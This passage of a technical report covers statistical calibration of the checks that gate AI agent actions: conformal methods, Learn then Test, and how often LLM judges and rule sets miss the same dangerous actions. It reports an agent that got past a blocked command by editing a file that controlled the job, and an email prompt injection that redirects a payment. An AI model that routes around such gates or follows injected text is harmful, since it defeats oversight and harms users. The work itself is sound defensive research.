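Saikali and Berger derived the likelihood-ratio test for several separate standards, each with its own normally distributed measurements. The test is a conjunction, meaning a product must pass on every standard, but it isn't the best one. It applies the same likelihood-ratio cut-off to every standard, which is needlessly strict for standards with more data. With 40 measurements on one standard and 2 on another, it requires a $t$-statistic of 2.82 on the first, although 1.68 would keep the same error limit. The Neyman–Pearson lemma doesn't guarantee that the likelihood-ratio test is best here, because the lemma concerns one fixed distribution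 of bad products and this problem has many. In practice, a gate should give each requirement its own threshold.

The hybrid does well when the refund model is extended to three checks for each of the three requirements. The table shows how many refunds with a single fault pass under each rule when the rule may hold 5% of acceptable refunds. In the last column, the scores of checks on the same requirement have a correlation of 0.72, and the scores of checks on different requirements are uncorrelated.

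| Rule for the nine checks | Bad refunds passed, independent scores | Bad refunds passed, correlated scores |
|---|---|---|
| One sum of all nine scores | 8.8% | 39% |
| A veto for each check | 3.2% | 14% |
| Sums within requirements, vetoes between them | 0.10% | 11% |

The hybrid is best in both columns, but it loses most of its advantage over nine vetoes when the scores are correlated. An owner whose checks share most of their errors could reasonably keep the nine vetoes, which are simpler. They also leave a clearer record, because a reviewer can see which check failed.

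Summing scores works only if the checks on a requirement respond to the same bad actions. The earlier two checks, one comparing names and the other payment cards, are better kept as separate vetoes, even though both concern the recipient. A refund to a relative scores high on the name check, and that score could cancel the card check's alarm. An exact check, such as code that compares the amount with a fixed limit, should also keep its own veto. If it never raises a false alarm, its failure has an infinite likelihood ratio, so no other score should outweigh it.

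The best weights can also be negative. Suppose two checks look for the same fault, and the average scores for good and bad refunds are 3 standard deviations apart on one check and 1 on the other. If the two checks' scores have a correlation of 0.72 within each group, the best weights are roughly 2 and −1. A high score on the weaker check then counts against the refund, because shared noise has probably raised the stronger check's score as well. These weights increase the separation from 3 standard deviations, using the stronger check alone, to 3.4, but they let an attacker pass the gate by scoring worse on the weaker check. Requiring weights of zero or more prevents this, and in this example it would mean dropping the weaker check.

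A rule for combining scores usually performs better on the data used to fit its weights than on new data. *Transformation Discriminant Analysis for Constructing Optimal Biomarker Combinations* reports this kind of gap for blood markers of liver cancer. It measures the probability that a random patient with the disease scores higher than a random person without it. For the most common marker, this probability was 0.81 according to the fitted model and 0.78 on data left out of the fitting. The gap can be larger when weights are fitted for several checks. An owner with only a few dozen labelled bad refunds may do better by putting the scores on a common scale and weighting them equally.

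## Calibrating the whole gate on labelled actions

To predict a gate's false-pass rate from its individual checks, an owner needs to know how the checks' misses overlap, which takes seven numbers even for three checks. The owner can instead run the complete gate on a set of labelled unacceptable refunds and count how many pass. That count already includes the effect of any correlation between the checks.

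The same count works for a conjunctive gate, a weighted sum or a hybrid, because it uses only the final decision on each action. The true rate may still be higher than the rate in the sample, and choosing thresholds on that same sample makes the gate look better than it is.

### A gate with preset thresholds

Suppose the owner fixes the thresholds before looking at the calibration set, and the $n$ unacceptable actions in it are independent draws from the mix of bad actions that the gate will face. A gate with a false-pass rate of $p$ then holds all $n$ with probability $(1-p)^n$, which is 9.9% for $p=1\%$ and $n=230$. So holding all 230 bad actions shows, with 90% confidence, that the gate's false-pass rate is below 1%. The earlier figure of 4,600 failure-free trials comes from the same formula, with a limit of one in a thousand and 99% confidence.

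A single false pass raises the required number of bad actions from 230 to 388. A gate that meets the limit can also fail the test by chance. With a true false-pass rate of 0.5%, half the limit, a gate has only a 32% chance of holding all 230 bad actions. At a true rate of 0.1%, the chance is 79%.

### Learn then Test

Most owners also want the data to help them choose the thresholds. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat this as a problem of testing many hypotheses. For a gate, the procedure has these steps:

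1. List the candidate settings in advance. Each setting is a complete set of thresholds, one for every check.
2. For each setting, take as the null hypothesis that its false-pass rate is above the limit $\alpha$. If the gate passes $m$ of the $n$ bad actions at that setting, the p-value is the probability of seeing $m$ or fewer false passes when the true rate is exactly $\alpha$.
3. Apply a method that keeps the family-wise error rate within $\delta$. With $N$ settings, the Bonferroni correction keeps those whose p-value is at most $\delta/N$.
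4. Choose any of the settings that remain, such as the one with the fewest false holds.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, *every* setting that remains after the third step has a false-pass rate of at most $\alpha$. The owner can therefore choose any of them, even by using the same data. If none remains, the owner has no certified gate.

This family-wise error rate is the chance of certifying at least one threshold setting that passes too many bad actions. The family is the set of threshold settings tried, not the set of checks. Trying more settings makes it more likely that an unsafe one will look safe by chance. A gate that passes 1% of bad actions has a 9.9% chance of holding all 230 bad actions in a test. With 20 such gates whose errors are independent, the chance that at least one holds all 230 is 88%.

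Four scores with ten possible levels each make 10,000 settings. At 90% confidence, the Bonferroni correction then requires a p-value of at most 0.00001 for each setting. The table gives the number of unacceptable actions needed when the gate passes none of them.

| Limit on the false-pass rate | One preset gate | Bonferroni over 10,000 settings |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 225 |
| 1% | 230 | 1,146 |
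| 0.1% | 2,302 | 11,508 |

Adding a fifth score with ten levels would raise the number of bad actions needed from 1,146 to 1,375. Each extra score requires about as many additional bad actions as certifying one preset gate does.

The Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary here, because neighbouring settings make nearly the same decisions. *Fixed-sequence testing* avoids it. The owner orders the settings in advance, tests each one at the full level $\delta$ and stops at the first failure. The procedure can certify a bad setting only if it certifies the first bad one in the sequence, which happens with probability at most $\delta$. This suits a conjunctive gate, because loosening a threshold never reduces the number of false passes. With 230 bad actions, the owner can start with very strict thresholds, loosen them along the planned path until the first false pass, and keep the last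 setting before it. However, the best combination of thresholds may not lie on the path.

The owner can also avoid the correction by splitting the data, searching all 10,000 settings on one set of bad actions and testing only the best one on another. The second set needs 230 actions if the gate passes none of them. The first set can be any size, but if it is small, the owner may choose a poor setting.

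Learn then Test can also enforce several limits at once, for example on false passes and false holds. The p-value for a setting is then the largest of its p-values for the individual limits. This is Berger's intersection-union test again, so testing several limits requires no correction. Suppose the owner of a preset refund gate with three requirements wants to show that, for each requirement, the gate passes fewer than 1% of the refunds that fail it. The owner needs 230 bad refunds of each kind, or 690 in all.

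Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method with two thresholds on an image classifier. One threshold flagged unfamiliar images, and the other determined which labels to include in the answer for the rest. The limits were 5% for familiar images wrongly flagged and 1% for answers that left out the correct label. They searched about a million pairs of thresholds using 8,000 calibration images. With $\delta$ set to 10%, the thresholds chosen by a more efficient variant of fixed-sequence testing broke a limit in 10% of repeated trials, as intended.

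### Conformal risk control

Learn then Test limits the chance of ending up with a bad gate. Conformal risk control needs less data but gives a weaker guarantee, about the average loss. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) assumes a single setting $\lambda$ and a loss that never increases as $\lambda$ rises. A gate with several thresholds fits if the owner ties them all to $\lambda$. For example, $\lambda$ could be a percentile, with every threshold set at that percentile of its own score among acceptable actions.

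Let $L_i(\lambda)$ be 1 if the gate passes unacceptable action $i$ at setting $\lambda$, and 0 if it holds it. The method picks the most lenient setting that satisfies

$$\frac{L_1(\lambda)+\dots+L_n(\lambda)+1}{n+1}\ \le\ \alpha .$$

The extra 1 stands for the next bad action, which nobody has seen yet, and treats it as a false pass.

The proof depends on *exchangeability*, which means the $n$ calibration actions and the next one are equally likely to have arrived in any order. Independent draws from one fixed mix satisfy this. Suppose someone could see all $n+1$ actions and choose the most lenient setting at which the gate passes at most a fraction $\alpha$ of them. The next action is equally likely to be any of the $n+1$, so it would pass with probability at most $\alpha$. The real method treats the unseen action as the worst case, so its setting is at least as strict as this one. A stricter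 setting can't turn a hold into a pass, so the bound of $\alpha$ also applies to the real method.

For a 1% limit, the formula needs at least 99 bad actions, compared with 230 for Learn then Test at 90% confidence. With 99, the method chooses a setting just strict enough to hold them all. The next bad action gets through only if it is harder to stop than all 99, which has a one in 100 chance of happening.

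That chance is an average over all the calibration sets the owner might have collected. A set that happens to contain only easy cases leads to a lenient gate. With 99 actions and no ties, the true false-pass rate is above 1% for 37% of those sets and above 2% for 14%. The two methods also differ on larger samples. With 1,000 bad actions and a 1% limit, conformal risk control accepts a setting with nine false passes, while Learn then Test at 90% confidence accepts at most five for a preset gate.

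The variation also appeared in an experiment by Angelopoulos and colleagues. They set the threshold of a model that outlines polyps in gut images so that it would miss at most 10% of each polyp's area on average. Across 1,000 random splits of the data, the mean share missed was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. Many splits therefore exceeded 10%, although sampling noise in the test images explains some of this. An average guarantee may be enough for a company that calibrates hundreds of gates separately, but the owner of a single refund gate has only one draw of calibration data and so has more reason to want the high-probability guarantee.

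Tying the thresholds together excludes most combinations. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) extends conformal risk control to several parameters and to losses that can rise as well as fall. One such loss is the share of *passed* actions that are unacceptable, which rises if a stricter threshold removes mostly good actions. The original method can exceed its limit by almost any amount on such losses.

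The extended guarantee depends on stability, which is how much the loss changes when one labelled action is added to or removed from the calibration set. The further one action can move the thresholds, the stricter the owner's target has to be. For an arbitrary loss and a single threshold with ten levels, the general bound with 1,000 labelled actions allows an excess of about 6.7 percentage points. That is too loose to be useful for a 1% limit, so the extension helps only when the owner can prove a tighter bound for the gate's particular loss.

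### Dividing a budget between thresholds

Joshi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *MultiRisk*, set several thresholds without tying them together, and their rule is a true conjunctive gate. A language model's response reaches the user unchanged only if every score is within its threshold. Otherwise, the first score to exceed its threshold decides what happens instead, such as a refusal or an added warning. Write $V_j$ for the cost of intervention $j$, and let $F_j$ be 1 if check $j$ is the first to fail and 0 otherwise. Each intervention has a budget $\beta_j$ for its average cost:

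$$E[V_jF_j]\ \le\ \beta_j .$$

The budgets therefore limit the cost of holds, not the rate of false passes. The algorithm takes the scores in order of priority and makes each threshold as strict as its budget allows. Loosening the first threshold sends more responses on to the second, which can push the second over its budget. Joshi and colleagues therefore use cautious estimates of the earlier thresholds when they set the later ones. Under exchangeability, each average cost then stays within its budget. A simpler version without the cautious estimates can exceed the budgets by any amount.

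The refund gate could use the same algorithm to control false holds. If the owner calibrated it on acceptable refunds only and assigned every hold a loss of 1, error budgets adding up to 5% would keep the average false-hold rate within 5%. Each hold counts against only the first check that fails, so overlapping alarms wouldn't waste part of the budget as they do with Bonferroni. The owner would still need to test the false-pass rate separately on bad refunds.

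The main experiment used PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset for training language models to be helpful and safe. The experiment set two constraints on safety and one on uncertainty, with scores from a language-model judge and from a filter that measures how surprising a text is. All three constrained quantities came out close to their limits. Both versions of the algorithm also did better than the other methods on the remaining goal, helpfulness. Joshi and colleagues point out that Learn then Test also applies to this problem, but its multiple-testing correction can make it too conservative.

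The other two methods only resemble a conjunctive gate. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) calibrates the fields of a tool call. In its example, an agent reads an invoice from an email, and hidden text in the email redirects the payment to another account. The email is a legitimate source for the amount but not for the account. Each field has a role, such as target, credential, command or content, and each role has its own threshold and risk budget. If a field's score suggests that untrusted text influenced it too much, the system restores a trusted value if it has one, and otherwise abstains or asks for help. A call can therefore go ahead after one of its fields fails, and the guarantee covers fields of a given role, not whole calls.

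A single budget for all fields can hide failures in a rare role. Targets made up about 12% of fields in the tests, so a 1% overall budget could allow violations in about 8% of targets. On the benchmark InjecAgent, a single 10% budget kept violations to 2.9% of all fields but let through every attacked target field. With separate thresholds and a 1% budget for targets, Rahman and colleagues measured violations of 0.0% to 0.3% across six models, but only 9% to 15% of legitimate work succeeded. Even this result used a diagnostic score that compares each field with the attacker's own text, which a real gate wouldn't have.

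The same dilution can happen in a refund gate calibrated on its overall false-pass rate if one kind of fault is rare in the calibration set. Separate limits for each requirement prevent this, but they need enough bad actions of every kind. In the field-level tests, a model's calibration set held 145 to 531 target fields but at most 22 credential fields. With only 22 credential fields, conformal risk control can't certify a limit below one in 23, or 4.3%, so Rahman and colleagues pool the rarest roles.

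Their budgets also use a different denominator from the false-pass rate. They limit the share of *all* fields of a given role that are both corrupted and allowed. If attackers corrupt only 1% of target fields, a system that allows everything meets a 1% budget. This problem didn't show up in the benchmarks, because 85% to 94% of their fields were attacked. The denominator also changes the figures in *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (Chen and Li, 2026), which calibrated when a model should submit its answers to coding problems. The model submitted wrong answers to 4.8% of all problems, but 8.1% of the answers it submitted were wrong.

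*Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers a chain of models that answer questions, starting with the cheapest. Each stage either accepts its own answer or sends the question on. One acceptance is enough, so the rule is the opposite of a conjunctive gate's and closer to that of Claude Code's two-stage classifier. At most one stage accepts an answer to each question, so the stages' risks add up exactly to the risk of the whole chain. For example, a stage that accepts its answers to 10 out of 100 questions and gets two of them wrong adds two percentage points to the chain's risk.

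Sun and colleagues use separate data to construct candidate settings, to choose one and to certify it. If any stage fails its certification, the system switches to a fallback. In tests on three question sets with an overall risk limit of 45%, every stage passed. Compared with calibrating only the chain as a whole, the method lowered the rate of accepted errors by 1.3 to 2.0 percentage points, and on one set it cut the cost by 30%. A limit of 45% is far too loose for a gate on an agent's actions, so these results are little evidence of whether the approach would work at 1%.

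### Collecting enough bad actions

The biggest practical obstacle is finding enough bad actions. If one proposed refund in a thousand is unacceptable, finding 230 bad ones in ordinary traffic means reviewing about 230,000 refunds. Finding the 1,146 needed with Bonferroni would mean reviewing more than a million. Anthropic's test of auto mode included 52 real overreaches. Even if the classifier had caught all 52, that would only have shown a false-pass rate below 4.3% at 90% confidence.

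Invented bad actions are much easier to collect than real ones, but any guarantee then applies only to the invented mix. Calibrating the whole gate takes more test cases than multiplying the miss rates of its individual thresholds would, but it doesn't assume that those misses are independent. It can't certify a miss rate much lower than one divided by the number of labelled bad actions.

Labelling errors can distort estimates of low false-pass rates. If 1% of the refunds labelled unacceptable are actually fine, a perfect gate would pass them, and the test would count them as false passes. That gate would have only a 10% chance of showing no false passes on 230 refunds labelled unacceptable. The opposite error is more dangerous. A reviewer who labels a bad refund acceptable removes it from the set of unacceptable refunds, and the refunds that reviewers misjudge may also be the ones the gate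 wrongly passes.

Actions from the same session are also rarely independent. An agent that has misidentified the customer may propose five bad refunds in a row, and the gate may treat all five alike. If 230 bad actions came from 46 such sessions, they would be only as informative as 46 independent ones, and a clean record would show a rate below 4.9% rather than below 1%. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with several fields from one episode, although their main results count every field. A cautious owner can draw one bad action from each session, but this makes the sample even smaller.

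### When the mix of actions changes

A calibrated gate's guarantee holds only while new actions resemble those it was calibrated on. If a gate stops every misdirected refund to a stranger but passes half of those to relatives, its false-pass rate rises from 0.5% to 10% when relatives go from 1% to 20% of the cases. Conformal risk control can correct for this by giving the cases involving relatives more weight, if the owner knows how much more common they have become. But a calibration set of 230 cases would contain only two or three involving relatives.

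*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), a stress test of Claude Code's auto mode, shows how large the change can be. The test used 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but its exact scope was not, such as "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812". They asked the agent to delete code branches or stored files, cancel computing jobs, or restart services. The requests varied in how specific they were, how many items they could affect and how much damage a mistake would do. A fixed rule determined which items the agent had permission to touch.

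The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that changed something. Of these, 142 were unacceptable, and auto mode passed 115 of them (81.0%). It held 22 of the 111 acceptable actions (19.8%). Anthropic had measured a false-pass rate of 17% and a false-hold rate of 0.4% on its own traffic. Nine misses among 52 overreaches would have supported a certified upper bound of about 26% on the false-pass rate, far below the 81% observed here.

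Ji and colleagues do not think the two sets of figures contradict each other. Their benchmark deliberately puts permitted and forbidden items side by side, whereas Anthropic measured accidental overreach in ordinary work. The benchmark results are therefore good evidence that auto mode's error rates depend heavily on the task, but they give a poor estimate of how often it fails in normal use.

The test also gives a reason to measure the whole gate and not just its main check. Auto mode lets an agent edit files inside the project folder without running the classifier, on the grounds that version control makes such edits easy to review. But some project folders in the test contained files that controlled live jobs and storage. In one case, the classifier blocked a command to cancel someone else's job, but the agent could remove the same job by editing the file that listed it. Such edits accounted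 for 51 of the 115 false passes. On the 160 actions that the classifier checked, it missed 70.3% of the bad ones and held 31.9% of the good ones, but both rates differ from what a user of the whole system would experience.

The labels and the sampling have the problems already described, but neither seems large enough to explain the result. A language model judged whether each action was acceptable under the rule, and a person who checked 50 of its judgements agreed with 44. The disagreements were about edits with no clear target and about whether a permitted change became unsafe when it was made by editing a file instead of using the proper command. Ji and colleagues allowed for related actions by resampling whole requests when they calculated the 95% confidence interval, which runs from 73.8% to 87.4%.

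Four months after the stress test, Anthropic reported that in its own tests, auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure. The later version that *Shall We Approve?* (2026) used in October still exempted file edits.

Some calibrated thresholds survive a change of conditions. Rahman and colleagues kept theirs fixed under eight kinds of change, including new models and new attacks, and violation rates always stayed within budget. They report this as an observation, not a guarantee. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) got much worse results with language models that extract information and answer questions. When thresholds calibrated on one dataset were applied to another where the model's usual error rate was above the target, they failed to meet the target in 14 of 16 cases. Adjusting the threshold after each result didn't help at any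 of the seven speeds tried.

Recalibration restores the guarantee, and for mathematics problems Chen and Li needed only a few hundred new labelled examples. The owner of a gate would have to notice that the mix had changed, then find a few hundred new bad actions. Kotte tested a monitor that correctly certified none of the 16 transfers, but it needs correct labels even for outputs that the system withheld. For a gate, people would have to check a sample of the held actions as well as the passed ones.

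## How far real checks on agent actions miss together

Multiplying the miss rates of several checks gives the rate at which they all miss only if the checks fail independently. In October 2026, Yang tested this by running five checks for dangerous actions on the same set of agent actions. Two language-model judges missed the same actions about five times as often as they would if they failed independently. A judge and a set of text-matching rules missed the same actions about as often as expected for independent checks.

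### Five checks on 1,119 actions

The 1,119 actions are ones an agent might propose, such as a database command or a change to cloud permissions. Of these, 560 are labeled "block", 379 "allow" and 180 "warn". Yang left the "warn" actions out of both error rates.

The actions come from three collections. The first has 300 actions, which the developers used to tune the rules. They wrote the second, with 630 actions, after releasing a version of the rules, and added a rule whenever an action exposed a gap. The third has 189 actions from areas the rules were not written for, such as cloud identity and software build systems.

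The rules are 174 search patterns applied to the text of the action, without a language model. The four judges are GPT-5.5, Claude Haiku, Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus. Yang hid the human-written description of each action from the judges because 126 of the 560 descriptions of dangerous actions contained a word that revealed the answer. Nobody rewrote the actions to get past these checks, so the results apply to a fixed mix of bad actions, not to a determined attacker.

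Haiku and Opus each missed 59 dangerous actions, or 10.5%. If they failed independently, 1.1% of dangerous actions would get past both, but 5.2% did. The rules missed 13.4%. If the rules and Opus failed independently, 1.4% would get past both, and 1.3% did. The table gives all ten pairs. Its last two columns show a measure explained below, calculated with two ways of counting a referral to a person.

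| Pair | Joint misses if independent | Joint misses observed | Layers, referral counts as a hold | Layers, referral counts as a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, Opus | 6.2 | 29 | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| Haiku, Sonnet | 10.0 | 43 | 1.28 | 1.30 |
| Opus, Sonnet | 10.0 | 49 | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| GPT-5.5, Haiku | 0.8 | 6 | 1.40 | 1.34 |
| GPT-5.5, Opus | 0.8 | 6 | 1.40 | 1.34 |
| GPT-5.5, Sonnet | 1.4 | 5 | 1.57 | 1.44 |
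| Rules, Haiku | 7.9 | 9 | 1.94 | 1.86 |
| Rules, Opus | 7.9 | 7 | 2.06 | 2.09 |
| Rules, Sonnet | 12.7 | 10 | 2.13 | 2.03 |
| Rules, GPT-5.5 | 1.1 | 2 | 1.80 | 1.88 |

A third judge added little. Haiku, Opus and Sonnet all missed the same 26 actions, where independence predicts about one.

### Multiplication-equivalent layers

Pairs with different miss rates are hard to compare by their joint misses alone. Yang therefore asks how many independent checks would produce the joint miss rate observed. Let $P$ be that rate and $g$ the geometric mean of the checks' own miss rates. If $n$ independent checks each missed a fraction $g$, all of them would miss $g^n$. Setting this equal to $P$ and solving for $n$ gives the number of *multiplication-equivalent layers*:

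$$n_{\text{mult}}=\frac{\ln P}{\ln g}.$$

Haiku and Opus have the same miss rate, so $g$ equals that rate, 0.1054. $P$ is 29/560, or 0.0518. This gives $\ln P/\ln g = -2.96/-2.25 = 1.32$, so the two judges are equivalent to about one and a third independent checks.

Two checks that overlap completely don't always score 1. The joint miss rate can't exceed the lowest of the individual miss rates, which sets a floor:

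$$n_{\text{mult}}\ \ge\ \frac{\ln(\min_i m_i)}{\ln g}.$$

The floor is 1 when the miss rates are equal and rises as they move apart. For the rules and Opus, $g$ is 11.9% and the floor is 1.06. Their score of 2.06 is above 2 because they missed the same action slightly less often than independent checks would.

When referrals count as misses, a pair of judges is equivalent to between 1.22 and 1.44 independent layers, and the rules with one judge to between 1.86 and 2.09. Complete overlap would give at most 1.17 for any pair of judges and at most 1.09 for the rules with a judge. All four judges together are equivalent to 1.65 layers, fewer than the rules with any one judge. A fifth judge from another company, DeepSeek, scored 1.26 to 1.34 when paired with each of the other four, so judges from different vendors did not fail independently.

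Yang also measured what an extra check adds to three judges. Across the four possible trios, the rules caught 86 dangerous actions that all three judges had missed, and the fourth judge caught 22, with some actions counted more than once. Adding a pack of cloud rules lowered the rules' own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the total stayed at 86 because the judges had already caught the additional actions that the pack caught. An owner who looked only at the rules' own miss rate would have wrongly concluded that the pack helped stop more dangerous actions.

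### Two ways to count a referral

Each check could also return "review", which refers the action to a person. GPT-5.5 did so on 47 of the 560 dangerous actions, the other judges on 2 to 17, and the rules on 3. Yang reports every result twice, once counting these referrals as caught and once as missed. The first count fits the usual definition of a false pass, since a referred action doesn't run at once. The second is more realistic for a system where nobody reviews the referrals or reviewers approve whatever they receive.

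Yang lists five conclusions that changed with the count:

| Result | Referral counts as a hold | Referral counts as a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate of GPT-5.5 | 1.4% | 9.8% |
| Correlation φ between GPT-5.5 and other judges | 0.15 to 0.25 | At least 0.33 |
| Layers for GPT-5.5 with another judge | 1.40 to 1.57 | 1.34 to 1.44 |
| Actions GPT-5.5 catches that all three Claude judges miss | 21 | 13 |
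| Comparisons in which rules plus a judge significantly beat two judges (second collection) | 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

Yang describes all five as reversals, although most are changes of degree. The first is the most serious, because the judge that is by far the most accurate under one count is ordinary under the other. In every case, counting referrals as caught favoured the judge that referred most. A published miss rate is therefore hard to interpret without the number of referrals. The study had no human reviewers, so it can't show which count is closer to what would happen in use.

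### Independent but weak

On the third collection, the rules missed 46 of 87 dangerous actions (52.9%), compared with about 6% on each of the other two. If the rules' misses had zero correlation with a judge's, the rules would miss the same share of dangerous actions whether or not the judge caught them. They would then stop about 94% of the judge's misses in the areas they were written for, but only about half in other areas.

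The same is true of an even weaker check, a blocklist of 50 patterns. It missed 85.7% of dangerous actions and caught only 9 that the trios of judges had missed, compared with 86 for the full rules. Its layer count with each judge was 1.91 to 1.97, but this is little evidence of a useful check because the floor was already 1.83 to 1.88. An owner needs to know both a check's miss rate on the kinds of action the agent will propose and its overlap with the checks already in place.

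The near-independence of rules and judges may not carry over to other data either. Yang also ran the rules and the three Claude judges on 558 risky shell scripts collected by another team. The rules missed 77% and the judges 60% to 73%. On a scale where 0 is complete overlap and 1 is independence, the rules and a judge scored 0.43 to 0.49, compared with 0.86 to 1.10 on Yang's own collections. Pairs of judges scored 0.11 to 0.19 on the scripts, so the rules still added more than another judge would have. But multiplying the rules' miss rate by a judge's would have underestimated how often both miss.

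### Whether rules and judges are independent

A correlation near zero in a sample doesn't prove independence. Yang planned a test that would establish independence if the odds ratio for joint misses was between 0.5 and 2, where 1 means independence. None of the four pairings of the rules with a judge passed. Their 90% intervals all extended outside that range: 0.31 to 10.02 for GPT-5.5, 0.56 to 2.32 for Haiku, 0.37 to 1.79 for Opus and 0.36 to 1.35 for Sonnet.

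Only the upper ends of the intervals matter for a gate, because a gate is safer when its checks miss together less often than independent checks would. Two of the four intervals, those for Opus and Sonnet, rule out a doubling of the odds, but only before any correction for testing four pairs.

The counts behind these intervals are small. The 7 joint misses of the rules and Opus are compatible with a true joint miss rate from 0.5% to 2.6%. All five checks missed the same action only twice. On the first collection, the rules and a judge never missed the same action. The gap between the two kinds of pair is clear only when the three collections are pooled, because the intervals mostly overlap within each collection.

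The pattern held when the model versions changed. During the main data collection, an older version of Opus answered 50 of the 112 Opus batches, although Yang had requested the newer one. Yang later repeated the collection with fixed versions. Individual miss rates changed a lot, with the older Sonnet missing 21 dangerous actions where the newer one had missed 95. But two judges together were still worth 1.20 to 1.37 layers, and the rules combined with one judge were worth 1.88 to 2.18. This is some reason to trust the pattern more than any single miss rate.

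It is less clear why judges miss the same actions. Eckhardt and Lee's theorem shows that variation in difficulty alone could explain this. Yang scored the difficulty of each dangerous action by how many of the *other* checks missed it, then calculated how much of a pair's excess of joint misses difficulty could explain. When only the other two judges were used to score difficulty, it could explain 54% or 62% of the excess, depending on how referrals were counted. When the rules were also used, the share fell to 32% or 48%. The data give no reason to prefer either way of scoring, so the share is not identifiable. The cause would affect what an owner should buy, because a judge with different training might not share the existing judges' biases but would still tend to miss actions that are hard for any reader of the text to judge.

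Yang found that encoded or otherwise disguised commands fooled two judges at once less often than plain commands did.

### Shared errors on other tasks

Experiments outside agent safety also find that language models tend to make errors on the same items, even when the models come from different developers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, close to Yang's figure for judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, compared with an expected count of less than one if their errors were independent. By Yang's measure, the nine models are worth about 2.6 independent layers in a gate where any one of them could hold an action. The three most correlated pairs all came from different families. Kohli also cites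 a 2025 study of more than 350 models by Kim and colleagues. On some benchmarks, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

Kohli found a much smaller role for difficulty than Yang did. Difficulty explained 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent voters would have achieved, or 14% with a finer division of the items. The two results don't contradict each other, because Kohli measured difficulty by how much human annotators disagreed, and an item can be easy for people but hard for every model.

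Lower correlation may not mean fewer joint misses. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) used simple classifiers to read 15 models' verdicts on true and false claims from the models' internal activity. With one classifier, pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another classifier, the correlation also fell, but the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. If the model from a different family is less accurate, that can cancel the benefit of lower correlation. The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so the choice of family looks minor by comparison.

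Pairwise correlations can also understate how often three or more checks all fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. Every model failed on 17 of them, or 5.2%. A normal copula fitted to all the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%, and one that lets extreme failures cluster predicted only 2.6%. With only 17 such problems, the 95% interval runs from 3.0% to 8.1%, so the existence of an excess is clearer than its size. Some of the excess could also come from wrong answer keys, which would make every correct model appear to fail.

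### When evaluators of agents disagree

A judge can be very consistent and still miss nearly every serious fault. Im (2026) ran 2,160 simulated customer-service conversations for an airline and a shop in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*. A language-model judge that read the same transcript twice gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, so running it again would have added almost no information. It agreed only 56.2% of the time with the benchmark's own scoring, which compares the final database with the correct one.

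In 11 conversations, human annotators confirmed that the agent had made a change that company policy forbade, such as cancelling a booking it should have refused to cancel. The judge passed 10 or 11 of them, even when it had the policy document or the full transcript. A stronger model passed 6. With the policy document, it failed all 11, but also most of the conversations that the agent had handled correctly.

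A simple rule caught all 11 while holding back fewer of the good ones. It compares whether the task called for a database change with whether one happened. The rule learns whether a change was called for from the benchmark's answer key, which a live gate wouldn't have, so the result adds less support for pairing rules with judges than it seems to. Im's result better supports the idea that a check with different information can catch what a judge misses. The rules and judges in Yang's study mostly read the same text, so their differences must come from how they use it.

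Im also found a common cause of false holds. In some conversations, extra gates read a summary of the evidence before deciding. In the cases Im traced, the summary left out the order status and the customer's authentication, so the gates rejected valid requests. Three gates that all read such a summary would make the same mistake.

### False holds on the same actions

Studies of agent checks seldom report how often several checks raise false alarms on the same action, although a gate's false-hold rate depends on it. Yang gives one small count, from 246 acceptable actions. The rules and the DeepSeek judge each raised 17 false alarms, 6 of which were on the same actions. If their false alarms were independent, they would share about one. A gate that holds an action when either check raises an alarm would therefore hold 28 acceptable actions, rather than the 33 or so expected under independence.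 The other four judges shared at most one false alarm with the rules.

Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) report a larger set of counts in *Same Operation, Different Permission*. They gave three language-model reviewers 1,215 access requests with known correct answers, such as whether a user may view a folder. Of these, 767 were lawful and 448 were forbidden. The reviewers were a small Qwen model, a larger Qwen model and Safeguard, a model built to apply written policies. The paper gives the number of requests each combination of reviewers approved when all its members had to agree, so the rates of false holds and false passes can be compared with the rates expected if the reviewers erred independently.

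| Reviewers | Lawful requests held | If independent | Forbidden requests passed | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Qwen, large Qwen | 119 | 120 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Small Qwen, Safeguard | 264 | 264 | 11 | 7.0 |
| Large Qwen, Safeguard | 181 | 187 | 0 | 0.03 |
| All three | 265 | 271 | 0 | 0.02 |

The reviewers held almost exactly as many lawful requests as they would if their errors were independent, so their mistakes added up with little overlap. Combined, the three reviewers held 35% of lawful requests, while the large Qwen model alone held 1.3%.

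The small Qwen model and Safeguard are close to the worst pair of checks a gate could combine. The small model held 85 lawful requests that Safeguard would have approved, but stopped only one of the 12 forbidden requests that Safeguard passed. The small model passed 58% of forbidden requests overall, so it would have stopped about five of the 12 if the two checks failed independently. In that case, it would stop this few only 1% to 2% of the time. Twelve cases are too few to say how strongly the two checks' misses overlap.

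Counting overlaps between separately tested checks may not be enough to predict how they behave together if the checks affect one another. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested seven safeguards one at a time on a set of harmless prompts. 60% of the prompts were refused by at least one safeguard, less than the 81% expected if the safeguards were independent. But the assembled system refused 83%.

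### Data that would settle the question

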